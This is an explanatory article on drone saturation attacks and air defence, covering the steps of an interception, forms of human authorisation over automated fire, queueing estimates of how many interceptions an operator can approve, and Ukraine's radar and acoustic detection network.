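# Drone swarms, saturation attacks and the pressure to automate air defence

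## What is a saturation attack, and what does a person approve before an interception?

Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down 918 Ukrainian drones overnight into 3 December 2026, over more than twenty regions and annexed Crimea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Russia Says It Shot Down 918 Ukrainian Drones in Overnight Attack* (2026). The ministry claimed 1,762 for the whole 24 hours. No independent party has verified either figure, as Fakti noted in *Russia says it shot down 1,762 drones in 24 hours*.

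Raids of this size are possible because the attacking aircraft are cheap. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia also launches under the name Geran. It is 3.5 metres long and made of foam and plywood, with a satellite-navigation receiver, a loud piston engine and a 40- to 50-kilogram warhead in the nose. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* puts its price at $20,000 to $50,000, against more than $1 million for a missile of similar range. The crew loads a route before launch. The Shahed is called a one-way attack drone because it flies into its target and explodes.

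Russia now mixes several types of drone in one raid. Of the 433 drones that Ukraine's Air Force counted overnight into 1 November 2026, 64 were jet-powered Shaheds, and the rest included decoys, cheap drones with little or no explosive that draw fire and attention, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). The jet versions fly at up to 600 km/h, more than three times as fast as the piston model, Basmat (2026) reported in *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*. Russia often launches missiles with the drones. On 1 December Ukraine's Air Force reported a combined attack of four ballistic missiles, 36 cruise missiles and more than 100 drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026).

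A saturation attack sends more targets at once than a defence can detect, decide on or shoot down. The number needed depends on the defence and on how quickly the targets arrive. Forty drones might saturate the guns around a single power station but barely strain the defences of a capital, and they are harder to stop if they arrive within two minutes than over a night.

A person who authorises each shot needs time to do it, and if enough drones arrive together, there will not be enough time for every shot. This creates pressure to automate, and some commanders and engineers conclude that machines must fire by themselves. Whether that follows depends on the steps between the first radar contact and the shot, and on which of those steps an attack overwhelms.

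### Swarms and mass raids

Journalists call almost any large group of drones a swarm, but engineers usually use the word more narrowly. The trade magazine European Security & Defence reserves it for groups of uncrewed vehicles that carry out a mission autonomously and in coordination. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, experts set the minimum at three drones. Drones in such a swarm keep exchanging their position and status over a radio network. They can divide targets among themselves, and if the lead drone is lost, another takes over.

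The idea of a drone swarm goes back to a 1987 computer-graphics paper in which Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules: stay near the others, avoid hitting them, and match their speed. A military swarm would also use tactics. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told The Cipher Brief about a swarm that would find air defences on its way, send some of its drones to draw their fire, and send the rest through the gap this opened.

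A mass raid needs none of this. Its drones share a launch plan and perhaps a target, but each flies alone after launch. Scientific American describes the Shahed as generally a "fire and forget" weapon that can neither report back nor receive a new route. When Iran sent more than 100 drones on the 1,700-kilometre flight to Israel in June 2025, they could not adjust to anything the defenders did. Their number made them difficult for Israel, whose pilots, radar operators and missile crews had to sort through many near-identical radar blips.

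Most current drone attacks are mass raids rather than coordinated swarms. The nightly raids on Ukraine use the Shahed and related drones. Some Shaheds in Russian service reportedly carry communication equipment, but a radio link to an operator falls far short of coordination between drones. Even in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, which launched 117 small quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases, the drones relied on remote pilots, with onboard software taking over when the signal failed.

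Real swarms exist at a small scale. The Cipher Brief cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times against Russian positions, with three to eight drones at a time. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the components for larger swarms existed but had not yet come together. Mike Studeman, a retired American admiral, thought true swarms were "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations. Those judgments are a year old and the field moves quickly, so they may be out of date.

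A swarm is vulnerable because it depends on its radio network. European Security & Defence calls intercepting the network's signals the first line of defence, since a defender who can detect them may also be able to jam them. Shaheds that don't communicate with each other don't have this vulnerability, and they can still saturate a defence if the attacker times the launches so that they arrive together.

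### The steps of an interception

Suppose one Shahed is flying towards a city.

Radar usually detects an incoming drone, perhaps with help from radio receivers and cameras. Small, slow, low-flying objects are hard to pick out at long range, so detection may come late. Detection opens the engagement window, which lasts until the last moment when an interceptor can still reach the target. During this window, a jet-powered Shahed at full speed travels ten kilometres every minute.

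Software then joins successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, altitude, speed and heading. If several sensors detect the same drone, the software must also merge their reports, or the drone will appear on the screen more than once. People do little in either step except watch for mistakes.

Identification, which means deciding whether a track is hostile, friendly or civilian, is harder to automate. Some radars measure the small frequency shifts that spinning propellers add to the echo, and software compares radio signals or camera images with a library of known drones. These methods show what kind of object it is, but to determine whose it is, the defender also needs flight plans, the positions of friendly aircraft and the direction the track came from. European Security & Defence describes a typical division of labour in a 2022 system from Rohde & Schwarz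 and OpenWorks, in which the camera searches for the drone and locks on to it automatically, then streams video to an operator for further analysis.

The next step is to rank the tracks by danger, based on how soon each will arrive, what lies in its path and how large its warhead is. Command software can do this continuously for every track, and manufacturers advertise this ability. Israel Aerospace Industries' Drone Guard, for instance, fuses the sensor data and sets the priorities automatically.

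The defenders must then assign a weapon. They may have jammers, guns on trucks, interceptor drones that destroy other drones by collision or explosion, fighter aircraft, and a few expensive missiles that they would rather save for ballistic targets. Software can suggest which weapon to use against each track. A commander may overrule it because of information the software lacks, such as an expected second wave at dawn.

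Authorisation is the permission to shoot. In the simplest arrangement, an officer looks at the track, the identification and the proposed weapon, and says yes or no. This step takes the least physical effort of any, and most of the dispute over automated air defence is about it.

After that, a person or a machine fires. A gunner may aim by hand, a pilot may steer an interceptor drone by video, or the interceptor may guide itself in the last seconds before impact (terminal homing).

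The last step is to check the result, because a drone that has survived needs a second shot while there is still time for one. This can be difficult, since a damaged drone may fly on and a jammed one may go off course and fall somewhere else. Ukraine's Air Force therefore counts drones that it has "shot down/suppressed" together. UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 71 drones* (2026) relays the Air Force's account of the night of 4 December 2026, which gave that number as 44, with up to ten drones still in the air at eight in the morning.

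Machines already do most of the detecting, tracking and sorting, while people mainly handle identification, the choice of weapon and permission to fire. In some systems, the owner can change the person's role with a setting. According to European Security & Defence, Drone Guard can respond in manual, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous mode. That description relies on manufacturers' claims from 2022 and gives no evidence of how well the autonomous mode works under attack.

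### Three ways to saturate a defence

An attack can overload a defence's sensors and guidance channels. A radar can track only so many objects at once, and a missile battery that guides its interceptors by radar can guide only so many at once. Drones that fly close together are harder to tell apart, and a decoy takes up tracking capacity and perhaps a guidance channel, just as a real drone does.

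A saturation attack can also use up the defender's interceptors. Magazine depth is the number of interceptors a defender has ready to fire, and every shot at a decoy reduces it. A battery that has 24 missiles ready and fires two at each target has none left for the thirteenth, however quickly its crew decided on the first twelve. Long attacks also deplete the supply. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in August that Russia had launched nearly 1,500 drones in four days, and Basmat reported that the waves went on for hours. Lasers and high-power microwaves partly avoid this problem because they run on electricity, though Pettyjohn points out that the microwave weapons have very short range.

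A saturation attack can also exhaust the defenders' capacity to decide. The crew must identify each track, rank it, assign a weapon and get permission to fire, and a crew that can do this for five tracks may fail at fifty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute quoted in Scientific American, describes drone salvos as "used as much to saturate air defenses as they are to attack targets". It says the salvos clutter radar screens and force command centres to decide where to use their better missiles, so a single salvo strains sensors, decision-making and missile stocks at once.

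Automatic authorisation only relieves the limit on how quickly people can approve interceptions. It adds no guidance channels or missiles, and a system that approves faster may run out of missiles sooner. Anyone who argues that a large raid requires automatic fire has to show that the defenders ran out of time to approve interceptions.

### Four forms of human authority

People can keep control over interceptions in more and less demanding ways.

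Under per-target approval, a person authorises each interception separately. The Altius, an attack drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can find and follow targets by itself. But its operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort each time, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive discussed in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In air defence, the equivalent is an officer who confirms every track before a launch.

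Under group approval, a person authorises the interception of a named set of tracks with one decision, for example all nine tracks coming up a river. Some weapons allow only group approval, because whoever fires them decides about everything in the beam. One is Leonidas, a microwave weapon made by the American company Epirus, which brought down 49 quadcopters at once in an August 2025 test at a National Guard base in Indiana.

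However, it can become unclear which targets belong to an approved group. The US Department of Defense allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A Just Security article discusses the case of a tank formation that scatters after a commander has approved it as a target but before the weapons arrive. A defender would face the same uncertainty if two of his nine tracks merged on the radar and a tenth joined them.

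Standing authorisation is permission given in advance to engage whatever meets set conditions in a set area and period. For example, the person who launches an Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for radar transmitters and dives into them, approves a kind of target but never sees the individual one. A defensive authorisation might cover any track below 2,000 metres that crosses the eastern boundary of a sector before five in the morning. A commander can give such permission to a gun crew or a computer, but a gun crew would still look at the target before firing.

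Under supervised automatic engagement, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles locally against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only equipment as targets. An example is a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it. The 2012 version already had this exemption and expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets.

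Standing authorisation and supervised automatic engagement can overlap, since a system that fires by itself also acts on permission someone gave beforehand. They differ in whether someone is watching and able to intervene while the system acts.

Public debate mostly uses two phrases for the human role. A "human in the loop" must act before the weapon can engage, and a "human on the loop" supervises and can interrupt. Just Security matches them roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. By that reading, both per-target and group approval keep a human in the loop, although an officer who approves nine tracks with one word has examined each far less closely than an officer who approves one. Supervised automatic engagement puts the human on the loop. Standing authorisation fits neither phrase well. With a supervisor, it comes close to "on the loop". If nobody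 is watching, a machine that acts on it is what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon system, which can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

Phrases such as "human in the loop" also do not carry the legal weight that people often give them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase did not appear in the department's policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made the same correction after the revision, noting that officials keep citing a requirement that does not exist. The department's directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the 2023 wording may not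 last.

In practice, the four forms differ in how many decisions a person has to make while the drones are in the air. Per-target approval requires one for each drone, and group approval requires one for each cluster. A standing authorisation moves the decision to the hours before the raid, when there is more time to think but less information. A supervisor of automatic fire decides only when to stop it. The question is which of these forms still work in a mass attack, and how much judgment a defence loses when it moves from a stricter form to a looser one.

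## How many interceptions can one person approve before drones get through?

The number of interceptions a crew can approve one by one during an attack depends on how long each drone stays within range and how long each approval takes. Armed forces rarely publish either duration, but simple arithmetic shows how the two combine and roughly how many interceptions one person can approve.

### The window for a single drone

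The engagement window closes when the drone reaches the last useful launch range, the distance at which an interceptor launched at that moment would only just arrive in time. If the drone flies straight in at a constant speed, the length of the window is

T = (detection range − last useful launch range) / speed

Suppose a radar detects a drone at 20 km and the interceptor has to launch before the drone comes within 5 km. The crew then has to act while the drone covers the 15 km in between. A piston-engined drone at 180 km/h (50 metres per second) takes 300 seconds to cover that distance, and a jet-powered drone at 450 km/h takes 120 seconds. The 20 km and 5 km distances, like the approval times below, are illustrative and don't describe a real battery.

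Let τ (the Greek letter tau) stand for the number of seconds an operator needs to examine and approve one interception. An operator who takes the drones one after another completes T/τ approvals before the window closes, and m operators who split the drones evenly between them complete

N = mT / τ

At 20 seconds per approval, one operator can handle 15 of the slow drones or 6 of the fast ones. If 40 drones arrive together, the defence needs three operators against the slow type and seven against the fast type. If the drones fly at 600 km/h, the reported top speed of the jet-powered Shahed, the defence needs ten operators.

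| Drone speed | Window over 15 km | Approvals per operator, 20 s each | Operators needed for 40 drones at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 300 s | 15 | 3 |
| 450 km/h | 120 s | 6 | 7 |
| 600 km/h | 90 s | 4 | 10 |

For the crew, doubling the drones' speed has the same effect as doubling their number. Earlier detection helps most against slow drones. Another 10 km of radar range gives an operator time for ten more approvals if the drones fly at 180 km/h, but only four more at 450 km/h.

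The numbers in the table are upper limits. The operator can't start at the moment of detection, because the software first needs several radar returns to form a track. If that takes 30 seconds, the 15 approvals become 13 and the 6 become 4. Interceptors also miss. If each one has an 80% chance of hitting and the crew keeps firing until the drone is down, a drone needs 1.25 approvals on average, so 15 approvals stop only about 12 slow drones. Each repeat shot also comes later, when the drone is closer to its target.

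N also counts tracks, not all of which are attacking drones. A decoy takes as much of the operator's time as a Shahed unless someone can tell them apart. Birds, friendly aircraft and the defender's own interceptor drones appear on the same display, and a person must decide to leave each of them alone.

The timing of arrivals matters just as much. When the 40 drones arrive 15 seconds apart, over about ten minutes, a single operator has time to approve interceptions of all of them if they are slow. If they are fast, he has time for about 35, provided he skips any whose window has closed. When all 40 fast drones arrived together, he had time for 6.

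### A steady stream of drones

A raid that lasts for hours looks more like a queue than a single rush. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a designer can treat the work of someone supervising uncrewed vehicles as a flow of tasks through a system and track how that flow builds up.

The simplest queue model is known as M/M/1. The two Ms stand for arrivals and service times that both vary at random, and the 1 stands for one operator. If drones arrive at an average rate λ, and the operator can approve at an average rate μ, the average wait before he gets to a drone is

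wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

An operator who needs 20 seconds per approval can approve three interceptions a minute. If two drones arrive each minute, the average wait is 2 / (3 × 1) minutes, or 40 seconds. At 2.7 drones a minute, it is 2.7 / (3 × 0.3), or three minutes. An increase of about a third in arrivals therefore more than quadruples the wait. At three or more drones a minute, the queue grows for as long as the raid lasts.

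Even if the operator has time to spare overall, drones have to wait for his decision when several happen to arrive close together. He can't use the quiet seconds beforehand to approve interceptions of drones that haven't appeared yet.

Some drones also wait much longer than the average. In the M/M/1 model, the share of drones whose interception is approved too late is e^(−(μ − λ)T), where T is the time window in minutes. At two arrivals a minute, the average wait is only 40 seconds, but about 14% of the fast drones, which have a two-minute window, would still get through. At 2.7 arrivals a minute, 55% would. For the slow drones, which have a five-minute window, the shares are under 1% and 22%.

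Reality differs from the model in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- The model has drones arriving independently at a steady average rate. An attacker who wants to saturate a defence bunches them on purpose, and the waits get longer.
- Approval times in the model vary a great deal, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every approval took exactly 20 seconds, the average waits would halve, to 20 and 90 seconds.
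- The operator in the model serves the drones in order of arrival, and none of them leaves the queue. A real operator would put the most urgent first and skip those already lost, so fewer than 55% would get past him.
- The formula gives the average that the queue settles at. At 2.7 arrivals a minute this takes an hour or more, and a short wave would end before the wait had grown to three minutes.

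A second operator helps more if both draw from the same queue. If each covers a separate sector with two arrivals a minute, an interception waits 40 seconds on average for approval. If they share the four arrivals a minute, the average wait drops to 16 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This only works if both can see every track and the software prevents them from approving the same interception twice.

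The total for a night is therefore a poor measure of the strain on a crew. The 433 drones that Ukraine's Air Force counted overnight into 1 November 2026 would come to less than one a minute for the whole country if spread evenly over eight hours. A crew's work becomes difficult when dozens approach one place at about the same time.

### What operators managed in experiments

Both calculations assume that the operator handles the drones one at a time, and psychologists have good evidence for this. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the finding that people can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time, so any series of them forms a queue.

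Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleague Mitchell studied a different task, in which one person directs several friendly drones. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of drones one person can direct. The usual formula divides the time a drone can safely go without attention by the time each intervention takes, and adds one. If a drone can fly alone for 280 seconds and each intervention takes 20, the fan-out is 15. Cummings and Mitchell added the time each drone waits for the operator to the intervention time. With an average wait of 20 seconds, the fan-out in this example drops to 8.

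The waiting times came from a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, while the operator replanned when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, armed and fired the weapons. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it, predicted capacity was 36% lower with the waits included than without them.

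If approvals suffered the same losses, the 15 slow drones per operator would drop to about 10 or 5, and the 6 fast ones to about 4 or 2. The percentages would probably be different for air defence, because a display can put the most urgent track at the top and sound an alarm, so the operator has less to overlook. But the same cause applies, because an operator absorbed in one doubtful track may not see that another has come within reach. The 20 seconds in the formula don't include the time he takes to notice.

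A study of missile controllers by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain comes closer to air defence. They tested 42 navy personnel on a simulation of controlling the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can be redirected in flight. Participants watched 8, 12 or 16 missiles on a map and had to choose which one to send when an urgent target appeared. According to a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, they could control up to 12 missiles, but with 16 their decisions and their grasp of the situation became significantly worse.

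This task resembles interception in that military staff match weapons to targets against a deadline. But the missiles on the screen were their own, so nobody had to identify them, and most required no action at any given moment. Supervising twelve missiles in flight is much less work than handling twelve drones that all need a decision within two minutes, so the result can't serve as an estimate of N.

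Other studies in the same review found lower limits for tasks that left more work to the operator. One estimated that one operator could handle five combat drones on a mission against air defences. Another tested four, six and eight, and its designers settled on four. A third put the limit at eight search munitions, but only with software that did not yet exist, which would find targets and divide them up without help.

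*Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US Defense Intelligence Agency review of research on air traffic controllers and drone operators, found the same pattern. It puts the limit at 16 craft when the operator only picks destinations, 7 for moderately complex tasks and 4 for complex tasks with craft of different kinds. It found no evidence that anyone can keep a complete mental picture of more than about 16 objects.

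An officer who approves interceptions may not need such a picture. Software could show him one track at a time, with its radar history and a camera image, so that he had to keep only that one in mind. But he would then not see how the tracks relate to each other, for example that an unidentified aircraft is following a friendly one home. Easy tracks probably resemble the simple cases in these studies and doubtful tracks the complex ones, in which case the average of 20 seconds would depend mostly on how many doubtful tracks a raid contains.

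### One commander and a hundred robots

Trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seem at first to contradict all of these limits. In its OFFSET programme, teams sent swarms of small ground robots and quadcopters through mock towns on army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

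At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time ran the swarm from a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. An algorithm estimated his workload from measurements of his thinking, speech, hearing and physical effort, plus a modelled value for visual demand. It classed 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload. The commanders often crossed the overload threshold but still completed their missions.

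The sample was only two commanders, both trained on the system, and the researchers belonged to the team that had built it. Their finding is good evidence that the task can be done, but weak evidence about how an ordinary soldier would cope.

The way the commander gave orders matters more for air defence. He mostly chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked suitable robots and sent them. He saw the robots as groups that shared a tactic, and he didn't have to authorise what each of the hundred did. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked them up in a table, so the trial didn't test identification, the hardest step to automate in air defence. It supports the idea that one person can direct many machines through group decisions, which is closer to approving interceptions in groups than one by one.

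### When the number of drones changes

Raids come in waves, so the number of tracks on a screen rises and falls. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people recruited online a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

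In the first study, 16 participants saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change, but workload ratings did. People tended to rate a clip as more demanding after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, they rated it as equally or less demanding.

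Another 18 people then saw between 8 and 24 drones, with larger jumps in the number. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more and improved when it dropped by that much. Several participants said large increases were stressful or made them panic.

The researchers caution that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. Their participants were also civilians at home who had no decision to make, and the two groups were small. Still, the direction of the effect is a problem for the formula, which keeps τ at 20 seconds whatever happened a minute before. If a sudden jump from 8 tracks to 24 makes people less accurate, an attacker who sends drones in waves benefits from the operator's extra mistakes as well as the longer queue.

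A test at the University of Notre Dame was closer to checking identifications. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 26 students watched recordings of simulated search missions with several drones. The drones reported what they had detected and why they were changing course, and some reports were wrong. In one, a drone had mistaken a ball for a person and followed it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them.

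These students had learned about small drones in a course but had no training on this display, and a practised crew would surely do better. But their task was very similar to that of an operator who approves interceptions, who also has to check a machine's detections against a video image while other reports come in.

### Errors and tired crews

The formula N = mT/τ does not account for the quality of decisions. An operator who spends two seconds on each track can approve the interception of 150 slow drones in the window, and a person will formally have authorised every shot. Suppose 95 of 100 tracks in a raid are hostile. An operator who approves all 100 without looking will be right 95 times, and the record of the first hours may not show that he has stopped checking.

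Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In one experiment from the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators accepted or rejected attack plans that combat drones proposed. Because the proposals were usually correct, the operators got into the habit of accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets.

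Studies disagree on whether operators do better when they must approve each action or when the software acts unless they veto it. In one study, operators directing up to four drones performed better, and trusted the system more, when they had to approve each plan. In another, operators scheduled tasks better when the software went ahead unless they objected. Approving every plan also creates more work, which is a small burden with four drones but a large one with forty.

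One of the few published decision times from real air defence comes from the American Patriot missile system. In Iraq its crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement the computer had chosen, and they failed to stop it from shooting down two allied aircraft. The review blames confusing and often incorrect displays, poor training and a tendency to go along with the computer. The 15 seconds were the time the system allowed, so they don't show how long a careful check would have taken.

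Crews also have to communicate with others while they decide. In the Tomahawk simulation, participants answered questions in a chat window, though their instructions repeatedly described this as their least important task. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) reported that many answered the chat first anyway and left urgent missiles waiting. She counted participants as fixated if they were still answering ten seconds after an urgent target appeared. Fixated participants scored lower overall, with a modest correlation of −0.29, but she hadn't planned this analysis and called it exploratory. The same is likely to happen in air defence, where commanders, neighbouring units and pilots all want answers during a raid.

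Cummings and Mitchell and the Defense Intelligence Agency both cite evidence that people perform worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. The operator who can make three approvals a minute reaches that threshold at 2.1 drones a minute. The stream of two a minute keeps him just under it, but the stream of 2.7 keeps him busy 90% of the time, so he would make more mistakes as well as having a three-minute queue.

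Most raids on Ukraine happen at night, and tired operators are slower. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to approve an interception at midnight and 30 seconds at four in the morning. At midnight, two arrivals a minute caused a 40-second wait. At four, he can approve only two a minute, so the same arrival rate creates a queue that never clears. Operators with too little to do during quiet hours also get bored and lose track of the situation. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) reports that false alarms tire crews and make them worse at telling targets apart, but gives no figures for either effect.

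### Missing measurements

Doroftei and her colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy are among the few who have studied counter-drone operators directly. They drew on COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project that tested counter-drone systems from several manufacturers. They write that in dangerous cases operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. They propose measuring how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, to get a camera onto the target, and to reach a verified decision. The last is almost exactly τ. They report that such measures worked well in trials, but they publish no values and kept the discussion general to protect participants' confidential data.

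Simulations have the same gap. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (2021) models a counter-drone operation with a "clarification" step, in which the defence and the traffic-management system for civilian drones establish a drone's status. This takes around 2.5 seconds per drone. An image-recognition program from earlier work took 1.16 seconds to detect and classify a drone. The simulation leaves out the operator's response time, which is probably longer than these two steps combined.

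Grigoraș and Mușat (2025) write in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that operators of current systems, including the US Army's, analyse every radar track by hand and activate weapons one by one. They argue that this overloads crews, causes errors and gives swarms time to break through, and that automated interception would be "completely free of human error". They may be right about the workload, but they give no measured times or error rates, and software can also make errors, such as misidentifying an aircraft.

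In its DASH-2 experiment, the US Air Force timed human staff and software on a related task, planning strikes on a given set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, though some of the software's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). The US Department of War described the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. In the follow-up, DASH-3, people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, compared with 97% for the best software, according to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

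These figures support using software to propose which weapon should engage which track. They don't show how quickly a person can check a proposal, because composing a plan takes far longer than approving or rejecting one. The figures also come from the service that ran the experiments.

No published trial appears to have timed air-defence crews approving interceptions one by one as the number of drones grows. There also seem to be no public figures on how crews' error rate changes when they have less time for each track, or on how their speed and error rate change over a whole night. System logs from Ukraine, Russia and Israel must contain such data, but those countries' armed forces have good reasons to keep it secret.

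The gap matters because the estimate depends heavily on the approval time, τ. If an approval takes 10 seconds instead of 20, two operators are enough for 40 slow drones arriving together, and four are enough for 40 fast ones. If it takes 40 seconds, the defence needs six operators for the slow drones and fourteen for the fast ones.

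## How does Ukraine defend against hundreds of drones a night?

Ukraine spreads the work of stopping a raid over many small crews across the country, so no single operator has to deal with all the drones. In the formula N = mT/τ, this makes m, the number of people who share the decisions, very large. But a machine gun on a pickup truck reaches only one or two kilometres, and at night a crew that has not been warned will rarely spot a drone before it passes. Ukraine therefore has to detect the drones early and tell each crew where to look.

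### Radar, microphones and observers

Radar gives the earliest warning. In late November 2026 Ukraine's Air Force first showed its Saab 340, a Swedish aircraft whose radar can track targets 300 to 400 km away, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* (2026). Allies also share data from their own reconnaissance aircraft. On the ground, Swedish Giraffe radars reach up to 100 km and smaller RADA radars reach 10 to 35 km, but Ukraine has too few to cover the whole country.

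Low-flying drones can also hide behind the curve of the Earth. A radar on the ground can see a target only up to a distance of roughly

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 10 metres up has a clear line to a drone at 2,000 metres from almost 200 km away. If the drone flies at 100 metres, the distance shrinks to about 54 km, and hills shorten it further. Radars also give away their position by transmitting, and Russia destroyed many of Ukraine's in 2022.

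Ukraine tracks drones with a network of microphones, which, unlike radars, do not transmit. Ukrainian engineers began building it in 2022, at first to detect cruise missiles in the gaps between radars, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*. General James Hecker, who then led the US air forces in Europe, said two engineers had started in a garage, fixing mobile phones and microphones to six-foot poles. In early 2024 he told reporters that the network had 6,000 sensors, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*. By July he put the number at 9,500, at $400 to $500 each, as Altman and Rogoway (2024) reported in *Ukraine’s Acoustic Drone Detection Network Eyed By U.S*. UNITED24 Media later reported 14,000 sensors, at $400 to $1,000 each, and said that NATO countries would pay for 15,000 newer ones to partly replace the first generation.

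The sensors alone would then have cost at most $14 million. Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary-general, put the price of the network at under 50 million euros, according to Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*. Ten Patriot interceptor missiles cost about that much.

*A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes each Sky Fortress sensor as a microphone in a small dish that concentrates the sound, mounted on a radio tower or telephone pole. Software trained on recordings picks out a drone's engine from the background noise. Russia has tried to change how the Shahed sounds, but this lowered the system's accuracy by only 3%, according to UNITED24 Media, which got much of its account from an anonymous engineer on the project.

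Sky Fortress's developers have published little about how the software locates a drone. The maker of Fenek, a smaller Ukrainian system, has been more open, and Focus' *Появился обновленный комплекс FENEK, который "слышит" крылатые ракеты* describes its method. Each Fenek sensor has several microphones, and the one nearest the drone hears it first. The delay gives the direction:

cos θ = c × Δt / s

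Here c is the speed of sound (343 metres per second), Δt is the delay between two microphones, s is the distance between them, and θ is the angle between the drone and the line through both microphones. If the microphones are 30 cm apart and the sound reaches both at once, the drone is at a right angle to that line. A delay of 0.87 milliseconds, the longest possible, means it is in line with them. A third microphone shows which side of the line the drone is on.

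One sensor gives only a direction. When two or more pick up the sound of the same drone, the software draws a line from each and places the drone where the lines cross. Fenek's maker claims an accuracy of two degrees, which at 3 km is an error of about 100 metres. The software repeats the calculation every few seconds to track the drone's speed and heading.

Fenek can detect the sound of a Shahed from 3 km away, a distance the piston-engined model covers in about a minute. If Sky Fortress sensors have no greater range, 14,000 of them could cover at most 400,000 square kilometres, about two thirds of Ukraine. The actual coverage would be smaller, because triangulation requires the sensors' areas to overlap. Goffus said the network covers the whole country up to 1,000 metres, so either its sensors have a much longer range than Fenek's or the coverage has gaps.

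Sound also takes nearly nine seconds to travel 3 km. In that time a piston-engined Shahed moves about 440 metres, and a jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h moves almost 1.5 km. Software can correct for the delay if the drone flies straight, but the correction gets less reliable as the drone gets faster.

Ukraine uses microphones alongside radar. About 20% of the targets that enter Ukrainian airspace are tracked by sound alone, according to UNITED24 Media. Volunteers have also long posted sightings on the messaging service Telegram.

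### Who orders the shot

A central computer combines the reports and sends the result to mobile fire groups, small teams that drive to meet incoming drones with guns or shoulder-fired missiles. Hecker said the crews see each drone's predicted route on an iPad. He said a person could learn to shoot the drones down in six hours, and that the network helped Ukraine bring down 80 of 84 drones in one attack in spring 2024. He was promoting the idea to NATO countries at the time, and no one has published an independent check of the figures for that night.

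The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) draws on two days its reporters spent in October with a territorial defence brigade outside the capital. One of the brigade's mobile fire groups has three soldiers and a heavy machine gun on a truck. One soldier fires the gun, another commands the group and runs the thermal camera, and the third guards them with a rifle.

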